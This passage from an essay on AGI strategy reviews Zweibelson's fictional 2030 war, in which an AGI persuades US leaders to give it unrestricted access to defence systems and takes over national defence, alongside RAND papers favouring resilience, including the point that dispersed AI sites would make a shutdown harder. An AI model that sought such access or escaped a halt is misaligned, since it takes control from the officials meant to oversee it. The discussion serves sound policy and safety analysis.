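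His example is a fictional war in 2030. An American AGI has helped produce nearly a century's worth of progress. It asks US leaders for unrestricted access to every defence system, claiming that only it can stop a Chinese AGI, and on 27 May it takes complete control of national defence. Within 12 hours the Chinese AGI responds, and the two systems destroy each other along with almost all advanced technology. The survivors don't know which side won and have roughly seventeenth-century technology.

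Officers could do very little in those 12 hours, which supports Zweibelson's point about conventional strategy. But the AGI asked for access beforehand, when people still had some control over the answer. A war college could stage that meeting, give the officers an AI adviser they trust that recommends granting access, and see who refuses. Officers at Carlisle followed GPT-4o's bad plan, which suggests that refusing might be difficult.

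Zweibelson divides opinion into three camps. "Boomers" expect AI to remain a tool, "doomers" expect a catastrophe, and "groomers" think that AGI is unstoppable but could bring great prosperity if managed carefully. He wants military leaders to see AGI as a contest over the future of civilisation rather than another arms race. Yet he also wants the "Free World" to win the race to AGI while avoiding the dangers that would remain for any winner. Like other supporters of racing, he faces the problem that winning may only determine whose AI escapes first if nobody can understand or control the system.

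His argument depends on AI becoming incomprehensible very quickly. A game is poorly suited to testing that, because a player's plans have to make sense at least to the player. But a game can test the human decisions made before that point. Ordinary military habits, such as limiting access and requiring two people to approve an order, may still be useful for those decisions.

### Resilience instead of a takeoff plan

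Mazarr assumes the opposite, that superintelligence will emerge gradually from many small steps and arrive in some fields long before others. Even a brilliant discovery would take time to become an advantage, because people would have to validate it and factories would have to make the product. He therefore worries less about one sudden shift in power than about a growing number of separate dangers, such as an engineered disease, an attack on power stations or an AI that causes harm on its own.

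His alternative to MAIM combines mutual restraint, better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, resilience. Resilience would include much stronger cyber defences, protection for critical infrastructure, public training and plans to keep essential services running when systems fail. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think that a hard takeoff is unlikely and that general resilience is the better investment.

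Two other RAND papers take a similar approach. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make sure it can survive whatever happens, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. It would protect its AI industry from attack and learn to counter an adversary's rapidly improving AI weapons. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats resilience and risk management as a source of competitive strength in their own right.

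These measures might be far too weak for a hard takeoff. A hospital that can operate for a week without the internet will cope much better with a cyberattack, but it can't stop an AI from improving itself. METR's finding that AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace makes Mazarr's gradual path somewhat less certain, although it doesn't show that a hard takeoff is coming. Mazarr accepts that a single dramatic threshold could change the situation, and says the measures would then act as "shock absorbers".

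Resilience is useful whether or not a takeoff happens, and exercises can test much of it directly. For example, a city can disconnect part of its network for a day to find out which services fail, and no one has to imitate a superintelligent machine.

However, some kinds of resilience would make a takeoff harder to stop. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry so that an enemy can't destroy it in a single attack. If a country spread its AI over 100 sites instead of 20, it would be safer from missiles, but its own government would find it much harder to shut everything down. Hidden sites would also make it harder for inspectors to verify a halt.

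The effect on racing depends on what the resilience protects against. Measures that limit the damage from an AI accident reduce the shared harm from a race, which may encourage both countries to join it. Measures that protect the loser from the winner may discourage racing, because they make coming second less bad. If such measures raise the loser's payoff from 20 to 60, accelerating alone gains a country only 12 points, so restraint can be stable even if better emergency planning has halved the shared harm to 15. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that people need enough stability between rival powers before they can build a world where they live alongside AI and keep meaningful control over their lives.
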